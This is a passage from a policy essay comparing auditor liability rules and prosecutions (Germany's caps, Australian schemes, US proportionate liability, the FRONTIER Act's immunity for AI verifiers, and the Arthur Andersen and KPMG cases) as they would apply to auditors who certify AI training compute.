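
| Client | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with publicly traded securities | €16 million | No cap | No cap |
| Other banks and insurers | €4 million | €32 million | No cap |
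| Other companies | €1.5 million | €12 million | No cap |

Lenz, a professor of auditing, told the German parliament that the draft law graded the caps by importance to the capital market. A law on compute certificates could grade its caps by model size instead.

Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021) emphasises the removal of the liability cap for gross negligence. The definition of gross negligence therefore matters a great deal. The careless auditor was probably grossly negligent by German standards, and would face unlimited liability if section 323 applied to compute certificates and the developer were listed. If a court found the same work only ordinarily negligent, liability would be capped at €16 million.

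The higher caps do little for investors and lenders. Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity* notes that, as before, only the audited company can claim under these rules. A lender has to either prove something close to fraud, for which there is no cap, or persuade a court that the audit contract was also meant to protect the lender. In the second case, the client's cap would normally apply to the lender too.

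The law firm Heuking (2025) reports that Bavaria's highest court excluded Wirecard investors' claims over EY's audit opinions from *model proceedings*, in which one case settles questions common to many. The court limited the procedure to claims against companies and others who have, or have taken on, a duty to inform the capital market. A client's right to information from its auditor can also expire. According to the law firm SZA, the Federal Court of Justice has held that the limitation period begins, at the latest, when the auditor submits its written report.

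The audit regulator acted faster than the courts. In 2023 it fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients, a ban that probably cost EY much more than the fine.

### Australia's caps tied to the fee

Australian states and territories let professional associations apply for schemes that limit their members' liability. An association can tie the limit to the member's fee, so that, unlike a fixed cap, it is higher for larger jobs. An independent body, the Professional Standards Council, approves each scheme, usually for up to five years. In return, the association has to monitor its members' work and handle complaints.

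Recent versions of the chartered accountants' scheme raise the ceiling for audit work in steps:

| Fee for the work | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Under A$100,000 | A$2 million |
| A$100,000 to under A$300,000 | A$5 million |
| A$300,000 to under A$500,000 | A$10 million |
| A$500,000 to under A$1 million | A$20 million |
| A$1 million to under A$2.5 million | A$50 million |
| A$2.5 million or more | A$75 million |

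The Australian ceiling applies to each claim separately. Suppose an auditor charged A$300,000 for a certificate that misled five banks, each of which lost A$100 million. If the auditor owed all five a duty, it would be liable for A$10 million to each bank, or A$50 million in total instead of A$500 million. The German cap covers the whole audit, however many people or mistakes contributed to the loss.

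The Australian ceiling binds third parties as well as clients, but an auditor can rely on it only if the auditor shows the court that it has enough insurance or business assets to pay up to that amount. The ceiling does not apply to claims involving fraud, dishonesty, death or personal injury. If a model attacked an Australian hospital, the ceiling would therefore limit the lender's claim but not the injured patient's.

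A chartered accountant who certified compute might be able to rely on this scheme. An engineering firm would need one from its own association.

### Proportionate liability in American securities law

Under proportionate liability, an auditor pays only the share of the damages that matches its share of the fault. The leading American example is the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which governs private claims under the Securities Exchange Act, mostly by investors who bought or sold shares while false information was in the market. The jury assigns each wrongdoer a percentage of the responsibility, and each owes only that percentage of the damages unless it knowingly broke the law, in which case it is jointly liable for the full amount.

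The 1995 Act states that recklessness does not count as knowledge here, which benefits reckless auditors. A careless auditor would not be liable in the first place, since the main fraud claim under the Exchange Act requires at least recklessness.

If one wrongdoer cannot pay, the others must cover some or all of the gap. They owe all of it to an individual whose net worth is under $200,000 and whose damages exceed 10% of that net worth. Each owes other claimants an extra amount in proportion to its fault, up to half of its original share. An auditor with a $100 million share could therefore pay those claimants as much as $150 million.

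These rules would cover few claims over a compute certificate. They do not apply to claims by a bank that made an ordinary loan, or by the patient. They also do not protect an auditor sued under section 11 of the Securities Act over a certificate in a developer's registration documents, because the 1995 Act extended proportionate liability under that section only to outside directors.

State law partly fills the gap. In Illinois, a defendant less than 25% at fault for a physical injury generally owes only its share of the damages, except medical expenses, for which it is jointly liable. An auditor 10% at fault might therefore owe the patient all the hospital bills but only a tenth of the lost wages. The rule does not cover the lender, whose loss is purely financial.

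### Limits by agreement, and a European recommendation

Britain's Companies Act 2006 (sections 532 to 538) voids most agreements that protect company auditors from liability, but it allows *liability limitation agreements*. Each agreement can cover only one financial year, and the company has to disclose it in its accounts. Shareholders normally have to approve it, though those of a private company can waive approval. The limit can be a sum of money, a multiple of the fee, a share of the loss or almost anything else.

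A court will raise a limit that is lower than what is fair and reasonable. In deciding what is fair and reasonable, the court may not consider whether the company could recover money from other wrongdoers, so the auditor's share does not increase because a director is bankrupt.

Companies have been able to sign these agreements since April 2008, but hardly any large listed companies have. Directors have little to gain from asking shareholders to give up part of a claim, especially if the auditor will do the audit without one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also regards such limits as a threat to auditors' independence, which deters British companies whose shares trade in the United States.

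A compute certificate is not an audit of company accounts, so these sections would not apply. A British auditor and developer could agree a limit without asking shareholders, although under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 most limits on liability for negligence must be reasonable. No contract term or notice can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. American law would probably also allow such a limit. The FRONTIER Act's section on yearly audits has much the same independence rules as the Illinois Act, but it does not mention liability clauses. The careless auditor could sign for a large developer on terms that left the developer with nearly all the risk. In New York, such a clause would not protect the auditor from the developer's claim if a court found gross negligence.

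In June 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit the liability of auditors of listed companies, except for intentional breaches of duty. It suggested three methods: a maximum sum or a formula for calculating one, proportionate liability, or a contractual limit subject to court review. It said the limit should bind third parties as well as the client, but should not stop injured parties from being fairly compensated.

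The Commission's main concern was that too few firms could audit large companies. It argued that volatile share prices had increased auditors' risks while insurance had become harder to get, and that unlimited joint liability might deter smaller firms from entering the market. The recommendation was not binding, and Britain and Germany have kept very different rules.

### The FRONTIER Act's immunity

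The FRONTIER Act would go much further than any of these schemes. Section 5(q) of the U.S. House text would make a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) "immune from suit and liability" under federal and state law for losses that result from, or relate to, a catastrophic risk that materializes in a model it assessed. As under California's law, the threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight.

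The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by *willful misconduct*. The bill borrows its definition from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. The claimant must show that the IVO acted:

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification; and
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

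The PREP Act also specifies that this standard is stricter than recklessness. If all three auditors in the example were licensed IVOs that had assessed the model, the careless and reckless ones would owe the injured patient nothing. Even the auditor that knew the compute figure was false would have a decent defence, because it may not have thought an attack on a hospital likely, let alone highly likely.

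The claimant would also have to prove all this by *clear and convincing evidence*, a standard between the usual civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence would be hard to get, because a court could not order the IVO to hand over documents until the IVO had been given a reasonable chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. IVOs' reports to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the public versions could leave out sensitive material. An employee of the IVO could tell the patient's lawyers what happened, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, points out that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft.

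A hospital that lost only property could not use the exception, even if the IVO had lied on purpose. The PREP Act came with a compensation fund for people seriously injured by the products it covers, but the FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs has no equivalent.

This reverses the usual priority of physical injury over financial loss, which the Australian schemes preserve. The lender that made a bad loan because of a false compute figure could still sue an IVO if it could establish a duty of care, because its loss would not come from a catastrophe. The injured patient would lose any claim for negligence.

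The argument for giving IVOs some protection is reasonable. An IVO has to judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough, and after a disaster almost any such judgment could look careless. The losses could far exceed what any insurer would cover, and the developer would remain liable to the victims. But the argument is much weaker for a compute certificate, which calls for far less judgment.

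### Who would get the immunity

The bill gives the immunity to IVOs and does not mention the separate yearly auditors of large developers, so an accounting firm that did only this yearly work could still face ordinary lawsuits. So could the auditor in the running example, whose developer had avoided the rules altogether and had no reason to hire an IVO.

The position is less clear if one firm does both jobs. The immunity covers "all claims for loss" connected with a catastrophic risk of a model that the IVO assessed, and it is not expressly limited to claims about the assessment. An IVO that also did the yearly audit or signed a compute certificate for the same model could argue that it was immune for that work too. If courts agreed, a firm that wanted to certify compute would have a strong reason to get a licence and assess the model as well.

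A claimant could exploit at least one drafting problem. The immunity requires the IVO to have assessed a "frontier model", but the bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance and safety measures. A court would probably treat a review of the framework as covering the models under it, although it might hesitate over a model trained after the IVO's last report.

### Losing the licence

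An IVO that could not be sued could still lose its licence. Section 3(c) would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence after a finding that the IVO had, for example, misled the government in the assessment plan it submitted, seriously departed from that plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

Another ground is that models the IVO verified have failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that their expected benefits do not outweigh their catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary would not have to show that the IVO was careless. To keep its licence, the IVO would have to prove that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure was due to the developer's inaction and not to any fault in its own work.

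The bill could therefore put an IVO out of business even if it took every reasonable precaution, yet protect one that lied to a regulator from paying damages after a billion-dollar attack. That IVO would keep its immunity even after losing its licence, because the bill requires only that it was licensed at the time of the assessment. An IVO that obtained its licence with a misleading plan would apparently still qualify.

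Revocation could put a start-up that does only this work out of business, but a global accounting firm would lose just one line of work. That line has few potential clients, since roughly five developers would need an IVO, according to the Canary Institute post. Revocation would not compensate victims in either case.

The Under Secretary would also need staff to find out that an IVO had failed. The Under Secretary could demand an IVO's unredacted reports and supporting material, but staff would have to read them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The sponsors' previous draft authorized $100 million a year for the federal AI centre that was to do much of this work, and gave it special powers to hire technical experts. The new bill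 provides neither the funding nor the hiring powers for the Under Secretary.

### Reactions to the bill

The immunity has received little attention. The official summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan covers the licensing of IVOs, the ban on misrepresentation and the penalties for developers, but not the immunity. The office's *What They're Saying* collects statements from about a dozen supporters, none of whom mentions it. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, praises a market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", although the immunity would remove the most obvious way for victims to hold them accountable.

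King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects reputation and the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs rigorous. This is the best argument for the bill's approach, but he also says that developers will avoid verifiers known to be slow, and a thorough IVO may well be slow. King wants Congress to require an IVO for any developer that passes either the revenue test or the spending test, rather than only those that pass both. That would bring more developers under outside assessment but also extend the immunity to more models.

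Critics have focused on other problems. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Better records would also help injured people, who would need documents to prove willful misconduct.

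The history of the bill on LegiScan shows no amendment to the immunity.

### Who pays for a $1 billion loss

Suppose the model attacks hospitals across a state, does $1 billion of damage to their property and seriously injures 60 people. The injuries make this a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, although the property damage alone would fall just short. The hospitals sue the developer and the careless auditor. They establish a duty and causation, and the court finds the developer 90% at fault and the auditor 10%. The developer is bankrupt and can pay only $300 million. In the last row, the auditor is a licensed IVO that had also assessed the model.

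| Rule | Auditor owes | Hospitals' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $700 million | None, if the auditor can pay |
| Proportionate liability | $100 million | $600 million |
| Fixed cap of $20 million | $20 million | $680 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | $700 million |

If the top-up in the 1995 securities law applied here, it would raise the proportionate figure to $150 million. A liability limit in the auditor's contract with the developer would not bind the hospitals, because they never agreed to it.

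If the auditor had known its certificate was false, it would lose the cap under a rule like Germany's and proportionate liability under a rule like the 1995 Act's. It would owe $700 million in each of the first three rows. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would still owe the hospitals nothing, and only the injured patients could try to prove willful misconduct.

The immunity could also leave an IVO owing more when an attack does less damage. Suppose instead that the attack injured nobody and did $900 million of damage. It would fall below both of the bill's thresholds, so the IVO would probably lose its immunity and could owe $600 million under joint liability. If the attack had done another $101 million of damage, the IVO would owe nothing. An IVO might argue that the bill protects it whenever a catastrophic *risk* materializes, even if the harm is smaller than feared, but the wording is unclear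 on this.

These figures assume that the auditor can pay. If it has only $50 million in insurance and assets, the hospitals get $50 million from it under either joint or proportionate liability. Requiring a firm of that size to carry more insurance would help the hospitals more than the choice between the two rules would.

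## The prosecution of Arthur Andersen

None of these limits on damages protects an auditor from prosecution, and a criminal charge can harm an audit firm far more than the fine that goes with it. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, which was one of the world's five largest accounting firms until 2002. Prosecutors charged the firm only over the destruction of documents, though people often remember it as convicted of certifying Enron's false accounts. The US Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction.

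### Andersen and Enron

Enron was a Houston pipeline company that had become a large energy trader. Andersen audited its public accounts and also sold it internal auditing and consulting. Judge Higginbotham (2004), in *United States of America versus Arthur Andersen, LLP*, records that Andersen earned $58 million in revenue from Enron in 2000 and expected $100 million the next year. David Duncan, a partner, led Andersen's Enron team of more than 100 people, many of whom worked full-time in Enron's offices.

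Enron kept some of its dealings off its books by running them through separate companies. Four of these were called the Raptors, and in 2001 Enron wanted to offset the losses of some with the profits of others. Andersen's accounting experts in Chicago told Duncan that this would be a "black and white" violation of accounting rules, but his team let Enron do it. One of those experts, Carl Bass, had already objected to other Enron accounting. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey 2003) reports that Andersen stopped consulting him on Enron after Enron complained.

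In June 2001 Andersen settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company. It paid a $7 million fine and accepted a court order not to break securities law again. Prosecutors later argued that the settlement gave Andersen a motive to hide its Enron papers, since a second violation could have brought much harsher penalties.

### Autumn 2001

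On 9 October 2001 Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation of Enron was "highly probable". The next day a partner, Michael Odom, urged 89 employees at a training meeting to follow the firm's document policy. The policy required staff to keep only what supported their audit work, but it also barred them from destroying anything related to threatened litigation. Odom said that if they destroyed something under the policy and a lawsuit arrived a day later, that would be "great", because anything of interest would be "gone and irretrievable".

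Enron announced a $618 million quarterly loss on 16 October. Its press release called a $1.01 billion charge "non-recurring", although Andersen's staff had told Enron that the description was misleading. Temple suggested that Duncan delete wording from Andersen's records that might show the firm had concluded this.

Andersen learned on 19 October that the SEC had opened an inquiry. On a conference call the next day, Temple told colleagues to make sure they followed the document policy, and on 23 October Duncan called an urgent meeting to tell the Enron team the same thing. Two days later, just under 2,500 pounds of waste paper left the Houston office, compared with a usual load of under 500. Another Andersen employee saw Duncan start to destroy a document marked "smoking gun", saying "we don't need this". The shredding stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.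 Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

Andersen said at trial that the Houston staff had been tidying neglected files before a visit from their Chicago supervisors. It also pointed out that it had kept many documents, including more than 1,600 boxes of desk files. It had itself reported the destruction to the authorities on 4 January 2002 and announced it publicly six days later.

### The conviction and its reversal

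A grand jury indicted Andersen on 7 March 2002, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment a week later. It contained one count, under section 1512(b)(2) of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade another person to withhold documents from an official proceeding or alter them. Prosecutors alleged that Andersen had persuaded its own employees to do so.

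Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson said in the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002) that Andersen faced a maximum penalty of a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. The fine was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue from Enron in 2000. Andersen called the charge a "gross abuse of government power" in a statement reprinted in Fox News' *Raw Data* (2002).

The trial began on 6 May. After seven days of deliberation the jurors said they were deadlocked, and the judge told them to keep trying. They deliberated for three more days and convicted Andersen on 15 June. Some of them told reporters that the decisive evidence was Temple's suggestion about deleting the wording, rather than the shredding. Andersen closed its public-company audit practice at the end of August, when fewer than 3,000 of its 28,000 US partners and employees remained. On 16 October the judge gave the firm the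 maximum sentence the statute allowed, according to *Statement by Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson* (Thompson, 2002).

An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2004, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it on 31 May 2005. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), reproduced by Justia, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that it is often proper to persuade somebody to withhold information from the government. A mother may advise her son to use his right to silence, and a lawyer may advise a client not to hand over privileged documents. Companies also commonly have document policies partly meant to keep papers from outsiders. Persuading somebody to withhold information is a crime under section 1512(b) only if the persuader knows it is wrong.

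The trial judge's instructions did not require the jury to find dishonesty. The judge told jurors they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed" that it was acting lawfully. The standard definition of "corruptly" in that region's courts required dishonesty, but prosecutors had persuaded the judge to remove the word and to add "impede" to the list of forbidden aims, so an intention to get in the way of government fact-finding was enough. The instructions also did not require a link between the shredding and a particular proceeding. Under the statute, the proceeding does not have to have started, but the Supreme Court held that someone who persuades others to destroy documents must have a particular proceeding in mind.

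The Court reversed the conviction because jurors who followed these instructions could have convicted Andersen of something that was not a crime, and the verdict did not show whether they had. It did not find that Andersen was innocent or that the evidence was too weak. Temple's note about a "highly probable" investigation would have helped prosecutors at a second trial, but they decided against one. In December 2005 the Fifth Circuit returned the case to the trial court at the government's request, and the prosecution ended (*United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP*, 2005). Duncan, who had pleaded guilty in April 2002, was able to withdraw his plea. No criminal court decided whether Andersen had knowingly approved false accounts.

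### What destroyed the firm

An SEC rule was a much greater danger to Andersen than the $500,000 fine. The rule barred a firm convicted of a felony from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver, which it would not promise to do. A company that kept Andersen after the indictment risked losing its auditor in the middle of the year, so the rule could drive clients away before any verdict.

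On the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, the SEC tried to prevent a panic by saying it would keep accepting Andersen's audits if the firm confirmed, among other things, that the same staff were still working on them (CNN Money, 2002). The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, predicted that any effects would be "temporary" (SEC, *Pitt Statement on Andersen Indictment*, 2002).

Andersen was already shrinking by then. Delta Air Lines, FedEx and Merck had left, and Brickey reports that the firm expected to lose up to a quarter of its US revenue even without an indictment. But most clients had stayed: Mises Daily's *The Demise of Arthur Andersen* reports at least 143 departures among 2,311 corporate clients, or about 6%, when Andersen was already carrying out the 7,000 layoffs it had announced in April. The early losses were serious mainly because they included some of the largest clients.

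Civil claims had also weakened the firm. It had agreed to pay $110 million over its audits of Sunbeam, an appliance maker, and $217 million over the collapse of a Baptist charity in Arizona. It also faced lawsuits over Enron. These claims probably made Andersen harder to rescue. Deloitte and Ernst & Young both ended merger talks with the firm in March 2002, because of liability concerns according to a newspaper headline that Brickey cites.

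Brickey concludes that Andersen's "own failings brought Andersen down", and she has good evidence that it learned little from earlier penalties. The SEC suspended one partner over Waste Management, but Andersen had promoted him to manage its global risks. He wrote the document policy that Temple and Duncan later invoked. A commentary on the website of MBELR, a Michigan law journal, agrees that the indictment sped up the collapse but was not necessary for it.

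Andersen's audits may not have been unusually bad. Eisenberg and Macey, in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, studied how often about 1,000 large public companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After controlling for the year and for the client's size, region and industry, they found no evidence that this rate differed between Andersen's clients and those of other large auditors. If Andersen's audits were no worse than its rivals', poor audits alone cannot explain why it collapsed and they survived.

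I think that Andersen would have come out of the Enron scandal a much smaller firm even without the indictment, and that the indictment removed most of its remaining chance of surviving as an auditor of public companies. Nobody can test this, because the indictment came only two months after Andersen admitted the shredding.

### What investors in other clients thought

If investors lost faith in Andersen's audits, the shares of its other clients should have fallen too. Researchers have looked for this with *event studies*, which compare a share's return over a few days with the return expected given the wider market's movement.

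*Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich 2002) found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell significantly in the three days after it publicly admitted the shredding, and that shares in the Houston office's clients fell further. The average loss was about $37 million per client, or more than $10 billion across the 284 clients in the sample.

The larger losses in the shares of Andersen's clients may have had little to do with Andersen. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, showed that oil prices dropped sharply over the same days. Andersen's clients, especially those in Houston, were also in different industries from other auditors' clients. Together, these two facts accounted for the larger losses. Two other Enron-related events also gave little sign that Andersen's reputation had affected its clients' shares.

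The indictment itself seems to have lowered the share prices of Andersen's clients. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) found that the market reacted negatively to these companies when the news came out, and more so where the fees suggested Andersen was less independent of the client.

Another possibility is that investors had reacted earlier. Doogar, Sougiannis and Xie (2007), in *Auditor Credibility Impairment Spillovers*, looked at 25 pieces of bad news about Andersen, starting before the Enron scandal. In twelve cases, shares fell significantly both for companies audited by Andersen and for companies audited by other firms. The strongest reaction came in June 2001, when the SEC penalised Andersen over its audits of Waste Management. The researchers looked for damage on days when the market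 had fallen, so other news could explain some of the losses. But shares in companies with weaker accounts and less cash fell further, as one would expect if investors had begun to doubt audits in general.

A later paper summarises a study by Callen and Morel that covered October 2001 to January 2002. The study found mostly insignificant returns on individual days, although Andersen's clients lost about 4% more than other companies over all the events combined.

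The evidence that Andersen's disgrace cost its clients' shareholders a lot of money is therefore mixed. The disgrace could still have hurt Andersen. Replacing an auditor costs a company far less than having an audit that nobody trusts, so a small doubt among investors may be enough to make the company switch.

### The corporate death penalty

After Andersen, defence lawyers often argued that charging a company could amount to a death sentence. Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2012) examined what happened to publicly traded companies convicted in the United States between 2001 and 2010. Of 51 companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 carried on much as before and eleven merged with or were bought by others on favourable terms. Four failed, none of them because of the conviction. Markoff concludes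 that prosecutors should seek convictions much more often.

This evidence does not cover audit firms, because the big ones are partnerships that are not publicly traded and so could not appear in the sample. Prosecutors may also have spared the companies most likely to collapse, in which case the convicted companies would be sturdier than those spared. Markoff makes an exception for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten, and an auditor barred from auditing is a very clear example.

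Samuel Buell, a law professor who helped prosecute Andersen, accepts that large audit firms were "exceptionally at risk" because they sell their reputation for honesty, but he still defends the indictment. According to *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, Corporate Crime Reporter's account of his book, prosecutors offered Andersen a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government files a charge but drops it if the firm keeps certain promises. Andersen refused and demanded that the government clear it.

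According to Brickey, however, Andersen itself proposed such an agreement, and the talks failed mainly because it would not admit wrongdoing as a firm and wanted less than the three years of probation on offer. Andersen's trial lawyer later said it would have accepted a deal like the one the bank Merrill Lynch received. Each side had reason to blame the other for the collapse, but the accounts agree that a deal was possible and that an admission of guilt was a major obstacle.

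### The KPMG agreement

The Justice Department made such a deal with another large accounting firm, KPMG, three months after the Supreme Court's decision. KPMG had designed and sold illegal tax shelters that produced at least $11 billion in false losses for wealthy clients. Although the case concerned tax advice rather than audits, a conviction could have endangered the firm's audit business.

Under the agreement, as the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) sets out, KPMG admitted the crime and agreed to pay:

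- $228 million for taxes that the government could no longer collect because KPMG had delayed handing over information;
- $128 million in fees it had earned from the shelters; and
- $100 million in civil fines for failing to register them.

KPMG also closed two parts of its tax practice and accepted an outside monitor for three years. Its payment was more than 900 times the maximum fine in Andersen's case, yet the firm survived. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reports that a judge dismissed the charge in January 2007, after KPMG had complied with the agreement. A legal commentary, *Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, states that a main reason for sparing KPMG was undoubtedly the fear of losing another of the few global accounting firms.

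### Charging the firm or the people

Prosecutors also charged nine people over the KPMG shelters, including a former deputy chairman, and later charged more. KPMG had an incentive to please the government, and under pressure from prosecutors it had limited and then stopped paying its former staff's legal fees. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court held that this violated the defendants' right to a lawyer, and it upheld the dismissal of charges against thirteen of them. A jury convicted three other defendants later that year.

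A firm is in one respect easier to convict than an individual, because US federal law holds it responsible for any crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the firm's benefit, even if senior managers knew nothing. Andersen blamed a few people in Houston, but the Houston office was not a separate legal entity, so prosecutors had to choose between charging the whole firm and charging individuals.

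*Indicting Corporations Revisited* calls the Andersen prosecution misguided. It argues that because a firm cannot go to prison or feel shame, civil penalties can do nearly everything a conviction would, with less harm to innocent employees. Buell, however, thinks a criminal charge has a special effect on reputation, and that companies would stop taking the threat seriously if prosecutors never charged any.

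Prosecutors have strong reasons to charge individuals first over a false compute certificate. Somebody has to sign it, and the knowing auditor's spreadsheet would identify at least one person who knew the true total. A prison sentence would punish that person without affecting the firm's other certificates. But if partners had signed false certificates for several developers to keep them as clients, and managers had rewarded them for it, convicting one partner would not change the incentives that led to the fraud.

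### A compute auditor in Andersen's position

The closest parallel to Andersen may be an auditor that certifies a false report through carelessness and later destroys records. Suppose the careless auditor certifies the 47-day report and commits no crime by doing so. Three months later, it hears that a federal agency is asking the developer about the missing 28 days. Its lawyer reminds staff to follow the firm's policy of deleting client data when a job ends. They delete their emails and the access records showing who opened which files. A partner also removes from an internal memo a sentence admitting that nobody asked for the job log.

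A prosecutor could now charge this auditor with obstruction if the people who gave the reminder knew they were doing wrong and had the inquiry in mind. The firm would then face a possible felony charge as well as a negligence claim. It would also have destroyed the access records showing that nobody opened the power bills, which were evidence that it was merely careless. Section 1512(b) covers only federal proceedings, so an inquiry by Illinois officials would come under state law. Employees who deleted the files themselves could also face charges under section 1519.

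The same deletions would normally be lawful before anyone expected an inquiry. Developers are likely to insist on quick deletion because training logs contain trade secrets. An auditor's contract should therefore let it stop deleting files as soon as it expects an investigation, and perhaps let it hand them to a neutral custodian.

Suppose only five firms are qualified to certify compute, and prosecutors indict one. If the indicted firm is an accounting firm, a conviction could bar it from auditing public companies, so a $300,000 compute job could endanger a business worth billions. An engineering firm would not face that bar. Either kind of firm would probably lose its compute clients quickly, because a developer pays for a certificate so that others will believe its compute report.

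If an indicted audit firm collapsed, its staff could take their skills to other firms. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) found that some of Andersen's former clients followed their audit teams to new firms, although companies with greater conflicts between managers and shareholders were more likely to cut ties. Compute specialists could move too, but their new employers would need fresh access to each developer's logs, and some might have conflicts of interest. The regulator would also have to decide whether to trust the indicted firm's existing certificates. It would do better to settle this in advance, for example by keeping them valid for a fixed period while another auditor rechecks those that reported a total close to the threshold.

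Prosecutors would probably offer the firm an agreement like KPMG's and charge the people who ordered the deletions. The agreement could require the firm to admit the facts and pay for the rechecks. But with only five qualified firms, each could guess in advance that it would get such an offer.

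## Whether heavy liability deters false certificates

An audit firm that expects a lenient deal from prosecutors might still fear a huge award of damages. The case for heavy liability is that this fear makes auditors honest and careful before they sign. It rests on four premises:

- auditors can detect false compute reports at reasonable cost;
- somebody often discovers a false certificate;
- the penalty then falls on the people who decided to sign;
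- the penalty is larger than the gain from keeping the client.

Where one of these fails, larger damages may still compensate victims, but they will prevent fewer false certificates.

### Detection and discovery

Auditors can easily detect the simplest false compute reports. Finding the missing 28 days in the running example would probably take a few days' work. Ruinous liability doesn't make chips secretly rented abroad any easier to find, so in those cases it mostly gives auditors a reason to charge more.

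A false compute report is less likely than false financial accounts to be discovered after the auditor has signed. False accounts tend to come to light because a company that reports profits it never earned eventually runs short of cash. A false compute figure has no similar effect, since the model works equally well whether its developer reported 8.1 × 10^25 operations or 1.30 × 10^26. The truth would probably come out only if an employee talked, or if an investigation or lawsuit forced the developer to hand over its logs. Outsiders can estimate training compute when a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, but the estimates are rough and developers often publish neither.

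### When a false certificate pays

For an auditor that knows a compute report is false and cares only about money, signing pays when

G > p × (min(D, A) + R)

In the formula, G is the gain from keeping the client, p is the chance of discovery, D is the damages a court would award, and A is the firm's assets. The firm pays the smaller of D and A, since it cannot pay more than it has. R is the future profit from other clients that the firm would lose along with its reputation. The formula assumes that discovery always leads to full payment, which favors the case for liability.

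Suppose the auditor charges $300,000 for the compute certificate but also sells the developer consulting, and expects $20 million in total profit from the client. The developer will leave if the auditor refuses to sign. The auditor has $50 million in assets and a 20% chance of being caught. Leaving reputation aside, it expects to lose 20% of $50 million, or $10 million, by signing, which is less than the $20 million it would lose by refusing. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof* because it can't pay damages larger than its assets, so damages of $10 billion deter it no more than damages of $50 million.

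The table changes the example in several ways. Each row starts from the first and makes only the changes listed.

| Change | Expected cost of signing | Gain from signing | Does signing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (damages of $50 million) | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Damages of $10 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Damages of $10 billion and assets of $150 million | $30 million | $20 million | No |
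| 50% chance of discovery | $25 million | $20 million | No |
| Discovery also costs $75 million of other business | $25 million | $20 million | No |
| No consulting for audit clients | $10 million | At most $300,000 | No |

The change in the last row is the easiest to make. Congress did this for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors of public companies from selling various kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

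Some judges have thought that concern for reputation is the main thing that deters auditors from certifying false reports. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a US appeals court reasoned that a large firm would lose far more than two years of audit fees if people thought it would hide a client's fraud. But Andersen had a strong reputation and still let Enron break accounting rules. A new firm may have almost no reputation to lose. Langenbucher points out that a start-up AI auditor might rationally choose to please its clients while it builds a reputation, whereas an established firm has a reputation to protect but may also have consulting work to lose.

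Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid but gives the auditor less reason to be careful. If a policy covers the first $200 million and the damages are $50 million, the firm pays nothing. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by making the firm pay part of each claim, or by charging more to auditors who don't read job logs. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, so an auditor that knowingly certified a false report would probably have to pay the damages itself, and its victims could collect only from the firm's own $50 million.

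### The partner's own calculation

The partner who decides whether to sign can gain from a false certificate even if the firm loses. Suppose 40 partners share the firm's losses equally, and the one in charge of the developer's account earns $2 million in bonuses by keeping it. If the firm lost its entire $50 million, that partner's share would be $1.25 million, so signing would leave the partner better off even if discovery were certain.

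Delay weakens the threat of liability further, because the partner responsible may have retired before the case ends. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020) found in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors’ Liability* that shareholder class actions against auditors in US federal courts took an average of 1,428 days from filing, or almost four years, when the auditor paid a settlement.

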